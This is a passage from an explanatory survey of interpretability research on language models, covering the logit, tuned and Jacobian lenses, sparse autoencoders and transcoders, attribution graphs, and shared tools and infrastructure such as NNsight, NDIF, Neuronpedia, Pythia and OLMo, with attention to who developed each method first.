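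Readers corrected part of the original interpretation in the same forum thread. The author had concluded that GPT-2 discards its input almost immediately and then works on predictions. Two commenters, Gurkenglas and algon33, suggested also measuring how similar each layer was to the input, because the first plots compared the layers only with the final output. The new plots showed that some input tokens stayed fairly visible, including the rare word "plasma", which the model had to copy later in the text.

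How well the lens worked depended heavily on the model. In 2021 nostalgebraist found that it did not extract useful information from GPT-Neo, a family of models from EleutherAI, and tried keeping the last layer in place before reading off the scores, which helped only partly. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) reported similar problems in two other models, BLOOM and OPT 125M. In more than half of these models' layers, the lens's top guess was often the token the model had just read, which is rarely a plausible next word.

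The lens systematically favoured some tokens, even where its guesses looked sensible. In a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion weights, the lens's average predictions differed from the model's own by 4 to 5 bits in most layers. By the same measure, the final predictions of two language models with 160 million and 12 billion weights differed by only 0.0068 bits. A researcher who saw a token become more likely from layer to layer could therefore mistake the lens's bias for a step in the model's reasoning.

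### Two repairs to the lens

Belrose and her co-authors worked at EleutherAI, the non-profit FAR AI and three universities. They traced the failures to two causes. The later layers may add something that is far from zero on average, and a direction that means one thing in an early layer may mean something else in a late one. Their tuned lens corrects for both with a matrix A_ℓ and a constant vector b_ℓ for each layer:

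TunedLens(h_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ h_ℓ + b_ℓ).

They trained A_ℓ and b_ℓ for 250 steps to make the lens's predictions match the model's final predictions as closely as possible, without changing the model. In models with up to 20 billion weights, the tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted text better.

A trained lens raises the same worry as a probe, since it may extract information that the model does not use. Training it on the model's own predictions, instead of on external correct answers, makes it less likely to learn something the model has not. Belrose and colleagues also identified the directions that most affected the lens's output and removed them from the model's activations. These directions tended to have an unusually large effect on the model's output too.

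Anthropic returned to the idea in July 2026 with the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. Its paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, calls the J-lens "a principled refinement of the logit lens". Like the tuned lens, it applies a matrix to the vector from each layer before the usual last step. Anthropic calculated that matrix by measuring how a small change in the vector affects the model's final layer, both at the same token and at all later ones, and averaging over a thousand prompts:

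J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, for all t′ ≥ t,

where t is the position of the changed vector and t′ the position where the effect appears. Because later tokens count as well, the J-lens can pick up a concept that the model is ready to mention but may never write.

When the researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect deeply, the lens displayed "halfway" and "done" while the model counted, although neither word appeared in the prompt or the answer. The lens can only show concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly uninterpretable in about the first third of the model.

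The method soon spread outside Anthropic. *JLence* reproduces it from scratch on one Apple computer with 64 gigabytes of memory, using open-weight models with up to 9 billion weights. Anthropic released a software library, which others used to prepare the *Jacobian Lens* files for specific models. Neuronpedia's *Jacobian Lens* introduces the method by asking the open-weight model Qwen how many legs a web-spinning animal has. To answer, the model has to identify the animal as a spider without writing the word.

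*A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper*, written at Anthropic's request, says the lens seems to work well with as few as 10 prompts of 128 tokens, which makes it practical even for frontier models. The reviewer wants to try it when auditing Google's Gemini models, mainly as a source of hypotheses. The original version is still used in teaching six years after nostalgebraist's post, which is required reading for a course at Northeastern University.

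### How a sparse autoencoder works

The logit lens describes a vector in terms of possible next tokens, but a model also represents things it is not about to output. These are hard to find by looking at single neurons, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

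A possible reason is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, and these directions overlap. The network can still work despite the overlap because only a few features are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is meant to recover the directions by rewriting each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary.

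Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023), in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, use a particularly simple version. The encoder turns an activation vector x into a list of coefficients c, one for each dictionary feature, and the decoder uses them to rebuild the vector:

c = ReLU(Mx + b)

x̂ = Mᵀc

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The rows of M are the feature directions, b is a list of adjustable constants, and x̂ is the reconstruction. Many other SAEs use separate matrices for the encoder and the decoder. Training makes the following loss as small as possible:

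L = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(c₁ + c₂ + …)

The first part is the squared reconstruction error. The second is a penalty on the coefficients, and α sets its strength.

Suppose that activations have two dimensions but the dictionary has three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8). The vector to explain is (2, 0). With b at zero, the encoder computes 2, 0 and −1.2, and ReLU changes the −1.2 to zero. The resulting coefficients, (2, 0, 0), rebuild the vector exactly. The table compares them with two alternatives, for α = 1.

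| Coefficients | Reconstruction | Squared error | Penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2.6, 0.8, 1) | (2, 0) | 0 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| (1.5, 0, 0) | (1.5, 0) | 0.25 | 1.5 | 1.75 |

The first two rows both rebuild the vector perfectly. Without the penalty, they would have equal loss, so training would not favor the row with a single active feature, which is much easier to interpret. As a side effect, the penalty also shrinks the coefficient. In the third row, a coefficient of 1.5 gives the lowest loss although the true value is 2, because the reduction in the penalty outweighs the extra error. In general, the best coefficient here is 2 − α/2, so a stronger penalty shrinks it further.

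Researchers also noticed this shrinkage in practice. Lee Sharkey, who helped introduce SAEs for language models, predicted it in a retrospective comment on his own work, and another forum user confirmed the reasoning with the same numbers, 2 and 1.5. Both later fixes described below came from labs.

### Who was first with sparse autoencoders

The underlying mathematics is much older than language models. In the 1990s, neuroscientists studied the visual cortex using sparse coding, which represents each signal with only a few entries from a learned dictionary. Bricken and his co-authors also list academic studies that applied related methods to word embeddings, the vectors that earlier language software used to represent words. One of these studies used a sparse autoencoder (SAE). In 2021, Yun and colleagues applied dictionary learning to the residual stream of a 12-layer transformer. The question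 of priority is therefore who first made SAEs practical for interpreting language models.

Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition*, from September 2022, set out the problem and, without singling out SAEs, proposed three ways to tackle it: building models without superposition, finding the features afterwards with dictionary learning, or combining the two.

Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge did so that December, in Conjecture's *[Interim research report] Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders*. Conjecture was a small AI safety company. The team built artificial activations from known features, with twice as many features as dimensions, and trained an SAE on these activations. To their slight surprise, it recovered nearly all of the true directions, even when the dictionary was up to eight times larger than necessary.

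Their results on a real language model, a six-layer transformer with 256-dimensional vectors, were much less convincing. SAEs of different sizes often found different features, so the team could not tell whether any had found the right ones. They suggested very tentatively that the model might have over 100,000 features, which would mean the method needed an extremely large amount of compute for large models. Sharkey later wrote that he regretted publishing that number, because people read too much into it, and that he suspected the SAEs had not trained long enough.

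Conjecture published these rough results early so that others could build on them, and volunteers replicated parts of the work in June 2023. One of them, Logan Smith, found that Sharkey's team had scaled the sparsity penalty in a way that made good settings harder to find. A forum post on 5 July reported that more than 600 features in a small language model each seemed to have a single meaning. Another, on 17 July, reported that SAE features were easier to interpret than those from other methods.

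The September 2023 paper by Cunningham and his co-authors grew out of these posts. None of them worked at a frontier lab. They listed affiliations with EleutherAI, MATS, the Bristol AI Safety Centre and the non-profit Apollo Research. Sharkey, who then worked at Apollo, supervised the project. They studied two models from EleutherAI's open Pythia family, with 70 and 410 million weights. A training run took less than an hour on one A40 graphics card.

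"Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models" (2023) compared sparse autoencoder (SAE) features with single neurons and with directions from standard statistical methods, using a procedure that OpenAI had published a few months earlier. In this procedure, GPT-4 reads texts that activate a feature and writes a description, and another model uses the description to predict the feature's activity on other texts. The more accurate the predictions, the higher the feature scores. SAE features scored clearly higher than the alternatives in the early layers, but the advantage was small by the last layer. One feature responded to apostrophes, and removing it mainly made the model less likely to continue with "s", as in "let's".

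The team also tested whether features affected the model's behaviour on sentences such as "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to". They ran the model on a version with "Vanessa" in place of "Bob", then copied some of the feature values from that run into the original run. They needed to change fewer SAE features than directions from principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, to make the model's predictions match those for the "Vanessa" version.

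But the reconstructions lost a lot of information. When the team replaced the activations in one layer of the smaller model with the SAE's reconstructions, the model's perplexity rose from 25 to 40. Perplexity measures uncertainty, so this was roughly like choosing between 40 equally likely tokens instead of 25.

Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on 4 October, a few weeks later. Its language model was simpler than either Pythia model, with only one layer and 512 neurons, but Anthropic used more data and analysed the results in more depth. It trained its SAEs on 8 billion activation vectors, compared with 5 to 50 million for the outside team, and its largest SAE had 131,072 features. Anthropic also trained a second language model from a different random start and found similar features in it. The median correlation between a feature and its closest match in the other model was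 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons.

So the outside researchers were the first to publish both the basic method and results on multilayer language models. This doesn't show that Anthropic copied them, because it had proposed dictionary learning before Conjecture's report and could hardly have produced its large study in the few weeks after Cunningham's paper. Bricken and his co-authors describe that paper as a parallel investigation and write that Conjecture's team deserves credit for focusing on SAEs while Anthropic was still exploring several approaches.

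The groups were also in contact. In its report, Conjecture thanks Trenton Bricken, later the first-listed author of Anthropic's paper, for comments. Sharkey estimates that the report sped up this line of research by between 0.1 and 4 months.

Once Anthropic's version had become famous, it was easy to forget that the outside work came first. A forum reviewer appears to have described the outside work as a reproduction of Anthropic's results. After another user pointed out the dates, the reviewer apologised for confusing the chronology and was more impressed with the original report. The outside team's paper, *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024), appeared at ICLR, a major machine learning conference.

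### Much larger autoencoders at the labs

Neither paper from 2023 showed that SAEs would work on a model people actually used. Only the companies that owned the leading closed models could test SAEs on them, because training an SAE requires the model's activations. In May 2024, Anthropic published *Scaling Monosemanticity*, in which Templeton, Conerly and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, although the SAE was trained only on text. Hoagy Cunningham, who had led the outside paper, was a co-author of the Anthropic paper.

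The result also exposed a problem with larger SAEs, which gain little from extra features if most of them are never active. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were dead, meaning that they did not respond to any of 10 million tokens, compared with about 2% in the smallest.

A month later, OpenAI reported a way to avoid most dead features. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4 using 40 billion tokens, and only 7% of the features were dead. They started the encoder and decoder with matching weights and gave dead features extra training to reconstruct what the other features had missed. Leo Gao, the first-listed author, had co-founded EleutherAI.

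Gao and colleagues also dealt with the shrinkage. Their SAE keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients and sets the rest to zero, instead of penalising large ones. In the example above, keeping one coefficient would give exactly 2. Even a good dictionary can miss much of what a model does. When the researchers replaced activations in GPT-4 with the SAE's reconstructions, the model's predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's computing power.

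Google DeepMind released *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a set of more than 400 SAEs trained on the open-weight Gemma 2 models, for outside use. It covers every layer of the two smaller models and selected layers of the largest. The SAEs set a feature's coefficient to zero when it falls below a learned threshold, and their training penalises the number of active features but not the size of their coefficients. Two of the paper's co-authors, Tom Lieberum and Neel Nanda, had worked on modular addition as independent researchers.

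| Work | Published | Language model | Features in one SAE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cunningham and colleagues | September 2023 | Pythia, 70 and 410 million weights | 1,024 in the main comparison |
| Bricken and colleagues | October 2023 | One layer, 512 neurons | Up to 131,072 |
| Templeton and colleagues | May 2024 | Claude 3 Sonnet, size not published | Up to about 34 million |
| Gao and colleagues | June 2024 | GPT-4, size not published | Up to 16 million |
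| Lieberum and colleagues | August 2024 | Gemma 2, about 2 to 27 billion weights | Up to about 1 million |

The largest dictionary grew more than 30,000-fold in eight months. Outside researchers lacked both the money to train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Claude and GPT-4 and access to the models. They could download Gemma 2, but training the full set of SAEs for it took more than a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, and about 20 pebibytes of disk space, some 20,000 times what a large home computer drive holds. Lieberum and colleagues say they shared the results because such requirements limited research outside industry.

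Feature counts are a poor measure of understanding. Researchers still have no agreed way to tell whether an SAE has found the features the model itself uses. Later tests compared SAEs with simpler methods on practical tasks. The labs did show that the method from the small Pythia experiments also produces many interpretable features in commercial models.

### Transcoders and attribution graphs

An SAE can show which features are active at one point in a model, but not how earlier features produced them. Much of the difficulty comes from MLP layers (multilayer perceptrons), the blocks of neurons that alternate with attention in a transformer. A single SAE feature typically involves very many of these neurons, each with its own nonlinear response, so a circuit that includes them all becomes too large to follow.

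A transcoder replaces the MLP with a wider layer in which only a few features are active. It reads the MLP's input x and learns to predict the MLP's output y:

z = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

ŷ = W_dec z + b_dec

L = ‖y − ŷ‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + …)

A transcoder's equations are almost the same as an SAE's, but a transcoder learns to do the MLP's computation instead of reproducing its own input.

This makes it easy to connect features in different layers. Suppose that feature i in one layer writes the direction d_i to the residual stream, and feature j in a later layer reads the direction e_j. Leaving aside attention and rescaling, feature i contributes

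z_i (d_i · e_j)

to feature j before the ReLU. If z_i is 3 and the product of the two directions is 0.5, the contribution is 1.5. The second factor depends only on the weights, so a researcher can calculate it once for all inputs. Only z_i changes from text to text.

Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, trained transcoders on language models with 120 million to 1.4 billion weights and found the transcoders at least as sparse, accurate and interpretable as SAEs. They then used transcoders to re-examine the circuit GPT-2 small uses to complete phrases such as "the war lasted from 1732 to 17", where it should predict a number above 32. Michael Hanna and two co-authors had described this circuit in 2023.

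The transcoder paper was a lab-mentored project. Jacob Dunefsky was at Yale and Philippe Chlenski at Columbia, while Nanda worked at Google DeepMind. Two months after the paper, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, which included a set of transcoders for the smallest Gemma 2 model and credited Dunefsky's paper for the design.

In March 2025, Anthropic applied a related design to Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its paper *Circuit Tracing* introduced cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. A concept that persists through many layers can then appear as one feature instead of many nearly identical ones.

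Anthropic used these features to draw attribution graphs. The nodes are the tokens of a prompt, the features active on it and the model's possible next tokens, and each link shows how much one node contributes to another. To calculate the links, the researchers replace the MLPs with the transcoder, add back whatever it failed to reproduce, and keep the attention patterns from the original run. They can then simply add up the contributions to each feature. Finally, they remove the nodes that matter least so that a person can read the rest.

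In one example, Claude had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The graph showed features for Dallas leading to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". When the researchers replaced the Texas features with ones for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This was evidence that the model used Texas as an intermediate step. According to *J-Space* (2026), Anthropic's companion paper, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, also traced how the model planned rhymes and which circuits it shared between languages. The companion paper reported that the graphs gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried.

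Outsiders could not check these graphs on Claude, but they soon got a tool for drawing their own. In May 2025, Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski released circuit-tracer, an open-source library they had written in Anthropic's fellows programme, where outside researchers work under Anthropic mentors. Its first version supported small open-weight models, including the version of Gemma 2 with 2 billion weights. For that model, it used transcoders from Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope, which were based on a design by two graduate students and their mentor.

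EleutherAI and the interpretability company Goodfire were among the groups that took up attribution graphs. In August 2025 they published a review of the method with researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Decode Research. Decode Research is the non-profit behind Neuronpedia, which hosts an interactive version of the graphs. Google DeepMind's next collection, Gemma Scope 2, combines SAEs and transcoders for Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion weights, according to *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026).

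Fellows have continued to work on the methods themselves. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 includes a report by Kevin Der, Harish Kamath and Ben Thompson, from the fellows programme, on SAEs that average over a whole turn of a conversation. A member of Anthropic's team edited the report, and the lab published it on its website as preliminary work. Readers who know only where it was published could easily credit the idea to the lab alone.

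## Shared tools and open models: how they work and who can use them

To use methods such as activation patching or the logit lens, a researcher needs a model with public weights, a computer that can run it, and software that gives access to its activations. Researchers outside frontier labs built much of this software and made it free to use. Northeastern University also lets other researchers use large models that are already running.

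### How a library reads and changes an activation

Most open-weight models run in PyTorch, a free programming library for neural networks. PyTorch computes one layer after another and normally discards each layer's output once later layers no longer need it. Researchers can attach a function, called a hook, to any layer. When that layer finishes, PyTorch passes its output to the hook, which can save a copy or replace the output before the next layer uses it.

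Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, give an example with Llama-3.1-8B, a language model from Meta with 8 billion weights and 32 layers. They use the prompts "The Colosseum is located in the city of" and "The Louvre is located in the city of". The experiment has four steps:

1. Run both prompts through the first six layers.
2. Read the activation at the last token of "Colosseum".
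3. Write it over the activation at the last token of "Louvre".
4. Run the remaining 26 layers as usual.

The model now completes the Louvre prompt with "Rome" instead of "Paris", so after six layers this one vector contains enough information about the landmark to determine the answer.

### TransformerLens and NNsight

Writing hooks by hand is tedious, and the code depends on how developers organised each model. Neel Nanda released TransformerLens in 2022 to solve this problem for GPT-2-style language models. In its original design, the library copies a model's weights into its own standard transformer, so the same line of code retrieves, say, the attention pattern in layer 5 of any supported model.

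The library also simplifies the weights without changing what the model computes. Many transformers rescale a vector x by a list of learned numbers γ before a layer multiplies it by its weight matrix W. TransformerLens merges the two steps:

W(γ ⊙ x) = (W diag(γ)) x

Here ⊙ multiplies the two lists entry by entry, and diag(γ) is a matrix with γ on its diagonal. For example, if a model multiplies a number by 2 and then by 3, TransformerLens stores a single weight of 6. A researcher studying the weights directly can then see the layer's whole effect in one place.

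The disadvantage is that somebody has to write a conversion for every new type of model. Conversion also slows loading. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues needed 20.6 seconds to load Llama-3.1-8B with TransformerLens and 6.0 seconds with their own library, NNsight. Once the model was in memory, activation patching took about a third of a second with either library.

NNsight leaves the model unchanged and wraps each of its parts, so a researcher can refer to any part's input or output in ordinary Python code. It therefore works with any PyTorch network, including image generators and networks that researchers build themselves. The logit lens example in NNsight's current documentation is only a few lines long.

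NNsight keeps each model's original code, including the names of its parts. GPT-2's layers are at `transformer.h` and Llama's are at `model.layers`, so an experiment written for one fails on the other. Clément Dumas wrote nnterp, an NNsight add-on that gives the parts of different models common names. It combines some of the convenience of TransformerLens with NNsight's direct use of the original model.

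Tools from 2026 focus on speed. Companies that serve language models to many users often run them with vLLM, which is much faster than standard research code but gives little access to activations. *vLLM-Lens* adds probes and interventions to vLLM, and its developers measured it at 8 to 44 times the speed of existing tools on a single graphics card (GPU). They describe it as less flexible than NNsight or TransformerLens, and expect a planned version of NNsight to match its speed.

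*Introducing: interp-engine* (Lin, 2026) presents another library based on vLLM, with 34 standard access points that have the same names in every supported model. Its developers compared its outputs with those of other tools on more than 50 models and found several errors in the other tools. A library that returns the wrong activation can produce a convincing false result, and running the experiment in a second library is an easy way to check for this.

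### Changing three neurons with NNsight

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues introduce NNsight with an experiment on Llama-3.1-8B. They give the model the prompt "The truth is the" and set three neurons in its 17th layer (394, 5490 and 8929) to 10 at the last token. The model's next word is then "lie". This takes three lines of NNsight code, or six lines with ordinary hooks.

The example demonstrates the software but is weak evidence that the neurons reverse meanings in general. To show that, a researcher would have to try many prompts and compare the results with those from randomly chosen neurons.

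NNsight does not carry out these lines immediately. In the version that the paper describes, it first records them as an intervention graph, a list of operations with connections to the model. The model itself is also a graph, C = (V, A, E), where V contains the values it computes, A the operations that compute them, and E the connections between the two. The intervention graph has its own values V′ and operations A′. Two kinds of connection join the graphs:

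- A getter takes a value from the model and passes it to an operation in the intervention graph, so the getters G satisfy G ⊆ V × A′.
- A setter passes a value from the intervention graph back to an operation in the model, so the setters S satisfy S ⊆ V′ × A.

In the three-neuron experiment, a getter fetches the neurons' values, an operation sets three of them to 10, and a setter writes the result back to the layer. A second getter fetches the model's final output, which the user has marked for saving.

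The combined graph must not contain a loop. For example, a researcher cannot overwrite layer 5 with something computed from layer 20 in the same run, because layer 20 depends on layer 5. That edit requires two runs, which NNsight can bundle into one request.

NNsight records the whole experiment before running the model, which programmers call deferred execution. It can check beforehand whether the lists of numbers have compatible sizes, so a typing mistake need not waste a run on a large model. More importantly, the record is a small file that another computer can execute. In later versions, according to NNsight's developer notes, the user's code instead runs alongside the model and pauses until the model reaches the relevant layer. Users still write their experiments in much the same way.

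### One loaded model for many users

The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF) runs experiments written with the NNsight library on computers at the University of Illinois. Northeastern University developed it with funding from the US National Science Foundation. When a user adds `remote=True` to an experiment, NNsight sends it to NDIF, where the model is already in memory. If the model is too large for one GPU, each GPU holds part of the weights and receives the full experiment. NDIF then returns only the values the user asked to save.

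NDIF accepts only operations on an approved list and gives nobody direct access to the weights, so that one user can't change a shared model for everyone else. Users can still imitate a change to the weights by altering the activations. Anthropic's internal tool Garçon, by contrast, lets researchers run any code, so each of them needs a separate copy of the model.

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed activation patching on a batch of 32 sentences to compare NDIF with the usual arrangement on a university cluster, where researchers reserve GPUs and load the model themselves.

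| Step | Own GPUs on a cluster | NDIF |
|---|---|---|
| Load Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0 s | 0.5 s |
| Patch one batch | 0.3 s | 1.0 s |
| Load Llama-3.1-70B | 43.6 s | 0.7 s |
| Patch one batch | 2.0 s | 2.4 s |

NDIF saves the loading time, but each batch takes longer because the request and results travel over the internet. With the larger model, the extra 0.38 seconds per batch would cancel the saving after about 114 batches; with the smaller one, this would take only about 8 batches. The paper describes NDIF as faster for models with at least 3 billion weights, which is true only if loading time is included. NDIF offers no speed gain to researchers who have enough GPUs and plan a long series of runs. It mainly benefits people who could not otherwise load the 70-billion-weight model.

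Waiting times also grow with the number of simultaneous users. When the team simulated 1 to 100 users of Llama-3.1-8B, the typical response time rose roughly in proportion to their number because NDIF processed requests one after another.

Petals instead splits a large model among volunteers' computers, each of which runs a few layers. To change an activation, users have to download it, edit it on their own computer and send it back. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues installed Petals and NDIF on identical hardware, with a connection of about 60 megabytes per second. The two were about equally fast at ordinary text prediction, but NDIF was much faster at activation patching because it edits activations on the server. Petals was designed mainly for text prediction, so the patching comparison tested a secondary use.

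### Which models NDIF offers, and to whom

NDIF's home page features four models in 2026: Llama-3.1-405B, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B, EleutherAI's GPT-J and the image generator FLUX.1-Schnell. NDIF's *Get Started* also mentions smaller versions of Llama 3.1 and models from the DeepSeek-R1 family. Users can request other open models, including checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). Several of the permanent choices are old, including Llama 3.1, released in 2024, and GPT-J, released in 2021.

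The service is free, but NDIF gives conflicting information about who may use it. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the publicly funded computers are for research and teaching by people with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. *Get Started*, however, describes all the models as open for public use and offers everyone a free access key. Researchers with neither US connection would need to ask NDIF whether they are eligible before planning a project around the service. The NNsight software has no such restriction, and the server code is also public, so anyone can set up a server like NDIF's.

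NDIF also has Workbench, a website for people who don't program. Students in Northeastern's interpretability course use it in class to apply the logit lens and then design experiments to test other explanations of what they see.

### The European pilot

Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany ran a trial copy of NDIF's set-up from 12 May to 25 June 2025. In *eDIF*, Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025) report that 29 researchers applied and the team selected 16, from seven European countries. The team favoured applicants with interpretability experience whose experiments would fit the available hardware.

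The server had eight GPUs with 48 gigabytes of memory each, and its three main models occupied all of them. The 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 took five, the 8-billion-parameter version took two, and GPT-2 small took one. Two models could not share a GPU, so GPT-2 small had 48 gigabytes to itself, although its weights need only about half a gigabyte.

Use grew from a few requests in mid-May to more than 700 on one day in late June. The server stayed up, but models sometimes froze, and some crashed when their weights were spread over several GPUs. Downloading saved activations took up to 30 minutes. Training a probe on thousands of texts requires saving many activations, so the internet connection can limit the work even when computing power is free. Training the probe on the server avoids most of this traffic.

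Participants rated the service's ease of use 4.2 out of 5. About half estimated that it saved them 10% to 30% of their time, a third said 30% to 50%, and one person said more than 50%. These proportions match only six respondents (three, two and one), and Heithoff and colleagues acknowledge that few participants gave feedback. All the respondents wanted to keep their access. The team had chosen these volunteers because they needed computing power, so their answers don't show how useful the service would be to interpretability researchers in general.

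Participants mostly used GPT-2 and the 8-billion-weight model, and only occasionally the largest one. The trial was short, and a small model is a sensible place to test new code, but access to a large model did not by itself lead most of the group to study it. Participants also asked for newer small models, such as Qwen and Gemma 3.

The team also tried to move the system to a larger university cluster in Erlangen. The model code needed few changes to run on that cluster's AMD GPUs, but computing time was available only in limited blocks, and a shared service has to run continuously. So Europe's existing supercomputers would not automatically give researchers an equivalent of NDIF.

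### Neuronpedia and its volunteer game

Neuronpedia is a website where people can look up individual neurons and features of language models without installing anything. Johnny Lin, a former Apple engineer, started it in summer 2023 as a reference on GPT-2 small's neurons. He soon turned it into a role-playing game with pixel art, leaderboards and an item shop. Players read texts that activated a neuron and explained what it responded to. OpenAI's automatic procedure then scored each explanation by how well it predicted the neuron's activity.

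Lin (2025), in *Neuronpedia is Now Open Source*, reports that players submitted more than 10,000 explanations, half of which scored higher than GPT-4's. Volunteers without training in the field could therefore do this task about as well as GPT-4, though not clearly better. The scoring was also imperfect because it often ignored context. If a neuron responded to "cat" only after a colour, as in "black cat", the explanation "the word 'cat'" could still score higher than the correct one.

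Lin had hoped to use the players' answers to train a model that would explain neurons automatically. He ended the game in early 2024 because it served only one part of one research question, and he wanted to help more researchers. In March 2024, *Announcing Neuronpedia* presented the site as a platform for work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

The game also probably could not have produced enough explanations. GPT-2 small has 36,864 neurons, so the players' 10,000 explanations would cover just over a quarter of them even if each described a different neuron. By March 2025, Neuronpedia held more than 50 million explanations of neurons and features in 11 models. Language models write explanations at that scale. These explanations are useful for searching, but a researcher who builds an argument on one feature still has to check what it does.

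In late 2026, Neuronpedia lists 40 models, from GPT-2 small to DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Each feature has a page showing the texts that activate it most strongly and the tokens it makes more likely. Visitors can type a sentence to see which features respond, or search more than 50 million features by description. They can also steer some models, which means strengthening a feature while the model writes and watching how the text changes. The site draws attribution graphs for prompts that users enter, and programmers can use most of these functions from their own code.

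Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Alibaba have released work on Neuronpedia, as have Fudan University, EleutherAI and individuals. In June 2026 the site added a tool for browsing more than 36,000 attention heads in 37 models, according to Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream*. Since March 2025, anyone has been able to download the site's code and data and run a private copy, for example to examine their own unpublished sparse autoencoders (SAEs).

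Decode Research, the non-profit behind Neuronpedia, also maintains SAELens, a library for training and using SAEs. *Assistant Axis, Gemma Scope 2, SAELens, New Circuit Tracing, and NNsight* (Chanin, Hanna and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent addition to the library that trains small SAEs on artificial data with known features, as Conjecture's team did in 2022.

### Models with a public training history

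Most open-weight models are released only in their finished form. A researcher can find a circuit in such a model but cannot see when it formed or which training texts produced it. EleutherAI released the Pythia suite in 2023 so that researchers could answer these questions. Its models come in eight sizes, from 70 million to 12 billion weights, with two versions of each size trained on slightly different copies of one public dataset. Within each version, all sizes saw the same texts in the same order.

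EleutherAI also published 154 checkpoints of every model. The first is the untrained network. The next ten are from training steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, when a network changes quickly, and the rest are 1,000 steps apart. To find out when induction heads appear, a researcher can run the same test on each checkpoint and compare the results across model sizes. All sizes were trained on the same data in the same order, so neither the data nor its order can explain a difference between two sizes.

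Since the data is public, researchers can also change it and resume training from a checkpoint. Stella Biderman and her co-authors did this in the paper that introduced Pythia. They replaced masculine pronouns with feminine ones in the last part of the training data, and the resulting models showed less gender stereotyping on a standard test. The unchanged models served as controls. The same experiment is impossible with Llama, because Meta has not published its training data.

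Pythia's models are old and cannot hold a useful conversation or solve hard problems step by step, so researchers cannot use them to study these abilities. OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, partly fills this gap. The institute publishes the training data, code and many checkpoints along with the weights. OLMo 3 has versions with 7 and 32 billion weights, and some are trained to follow instructions or to reason at length before they answer. The institute also released checkpoints from these later stages of training, so a researcher can test whether, for example, a circuit for refusing requests exists before the model learns to act as an assistant.

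Neuronpedia has SAEs that outside researchers made for both OLMo 3 sizes. Someone who finds an unexpected feature can search the training data for texts that activate it, then look for the same direction in earlier checkpoints. If the SAE fails on an early checkpoint, the model may still have represented the same thing at that stage, but in another direction. Training a new SAE on that checkpoint would help show whether the model represented it at all.

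Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collections support other kinds of experiment. They include trained SAEs, so researchers can skip that expensive step and start with the features. Researchers cannot trace a feature back to its origin, because Google has not published Gemma's training data or checkpoints. Gemma Scope 2 covers ten Gemma 3 models, with a basic and an instruction-following version of each of five sizes. Chanin and colleagues put the total at more than 64 million SAE and transcoder features. Researchers can compare features before and after instruction training, or look for the same feature in a small and a large model. Because everyone who uses the collection works with the same features, teams can check each other's results more easily, but any flaw in the SAEs affects all of their studies.

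### What the usage figures measure

NDIF reports that people at more than 100 universities and labs use its tools, and it reports over 1,000 research citations. Its NNsight tool had 891 stars on GitHub, a code-sharing site, in April 2026. Neuronpedia had 794 that month, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

A GitHub star is a one-click bookmark, and many people who give one never run the program. Stars also leave out most of Neuronpedia's users, who visit the website and have no reason to look at its code. Download counts can also misstate use, since automated tests may install a package many times a day, while a single installation can serve thousands of people. For instance, Neuronpedia has run several of its models with NNsight, so its visitors have used NNsight without downloading it.

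Citations are a more direct sign of research use, but a paper may cite a tool only to mention that it exists. Other papers rely on a tool without citing it, which is one reason NDIF asks its users to report their publications by email. A 2026 NDIF conference abstract lists some of the questions that researchers have studied with NDIF's tools, including how models encode a concept in several languages and how they keep track of what people believe. To judge the tools' value to research, one would have to check whether the results of each study held up and whether the researchers could have obtained them without the tool.

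## Limits on compute and model access: calculations and counts of papers

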